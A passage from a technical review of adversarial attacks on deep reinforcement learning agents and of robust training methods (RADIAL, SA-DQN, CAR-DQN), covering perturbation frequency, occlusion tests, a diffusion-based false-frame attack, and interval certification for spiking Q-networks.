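Each of these methods protects against a particular set of perturbations. Oikarinen and colleagues stress that theirs does not address other changes, such as altered conditions in the environment. They also tested PPO agents on games with automatically generated levels. On new levels of Fruitbot, a RADIAL agent and an ordinary agent both averaged 26.1 points without an attack. Under PGD at 5/255, the RADIAL agent averaged 25.8 and the ordinary agent 8.5. The protection therefore carried over to new levels, but RADIAL did not improve play on them when there was no attack.

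Robust training can also change which perturbations a policy is vulnerable to. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) searched for the smallest perturbations that changed the chosen action in Road Runner, Bank Heist and Freeway. The perturbations found for SA-DQN policies were concentrated at lower spatial frequencies than those found for ordinary policies, so they varied more smoothly across the image. For example, a gradual brightening from left to right has a lower spatial frequency than fine grain.

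Korkmaz concludes that adversarially trained policies may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes, but the result does not fully establish this. If training blocks most high-frequency attacks, the remaining attacks will be mostly low-frequency even if the policy is no more sensitive to them than before. Measuring how large a low-frequency change each policy can withstand would settle the question.

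Korkmaz also reports changing SA-DQN's actions with perturbations smaller than 1/255. A valid certificate rules this out for the frames it covers, so the attacks must have succeeded on uncertified frames or on a network without certificates, such as one trained with a PGD search.

Korkmaz sets one pixel at a time to black and records how much value the agent loses by choosing a different action, which is the closest the work comes to an occlusion test. In Pong, this sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of about 2,480 pixels for the ordinary policy, but only about four for the robust one. (These figures are the square of the published ratio of the $\ell_1$ to the $\ell_2$ norm, which equals $\sqrt k$ if $k$ pixels matter equally.) Robust training with a budget of 1/255 offers no guarantee against blackened pixels, because turning a pixel black can change its value by much more than that.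 The test also does not measure how the score changes when a bar hides hundreds of pixels together.

The diffusion attack that Sun and colleagues (not the S-DQN team) published in 2025 goes further outside the budget. Its image generator trains on ordinary play. During the attack, it favours false frames that make the victim choose actions with low Q-values in the true state. A second network steers it away from images that look unrealistic. The attacker needs the victim's policy and the true state at every step, but can reuse the generator against other policies without retraining it.

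One version only removes something from the real scene, like the pedestrians at the crossing. The other shows the driving agent a consistent but false sequence of events, such as leaving the crossing while the car is still in front of it. In both cases, the false frame could be a correct view of a different situation, where driving on is right, so the assumption behind CAR-DQN fails, just as it does when a bar hides the ball. Smoother Q-values cannot solve this problem, because the agent may already be choosing the best action for what it sees. The agent would need information that the attacker does not control, such as another sensor.

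### Robust training for a spiking policy

The main experiments with SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN, CAR-DQN and S-DQN use standard networks and do not cover part of the screen, so they don't show how robust training would affect results on the Breakout bar test or whether it would work for a spiking Q-network. Robust training might help if a bar mainly confuses the network rather than hiding what the agent needs to see. However, these networks have trained only with changes of a few grey levels, and a bar can change pixels by much more.

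The robust losses should in principle work with direct training, because they require only the Q-values or bounds on them, and surrogate gradients can adjust the weights. Interval bounds would also make it possible to certify a spiking policy without relying on an attacker's surrogate. For example, a unit with a threshold of 1 can't fire if its voltage must lie between 0.7 and 0.9, but it might if the interval is 0.9 to 1.05, so the calculation then has to pass on both possible outputs, 0 and 1.

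The intervals would probably widen quickly. In this example, the unit's voltage after the step could be 0 if it fired and reset, or anywhere from 0.9 up to the threshold if it did not. A simple interval has to cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so the next step starts with almost no information about the unit's charge. This problem can repeat over eight steps and several layers. Useful certificates for spiking policies may therefore need either bounds that keep the two cases separate, which take more computation, or training that keeps voltages away from the threshold.
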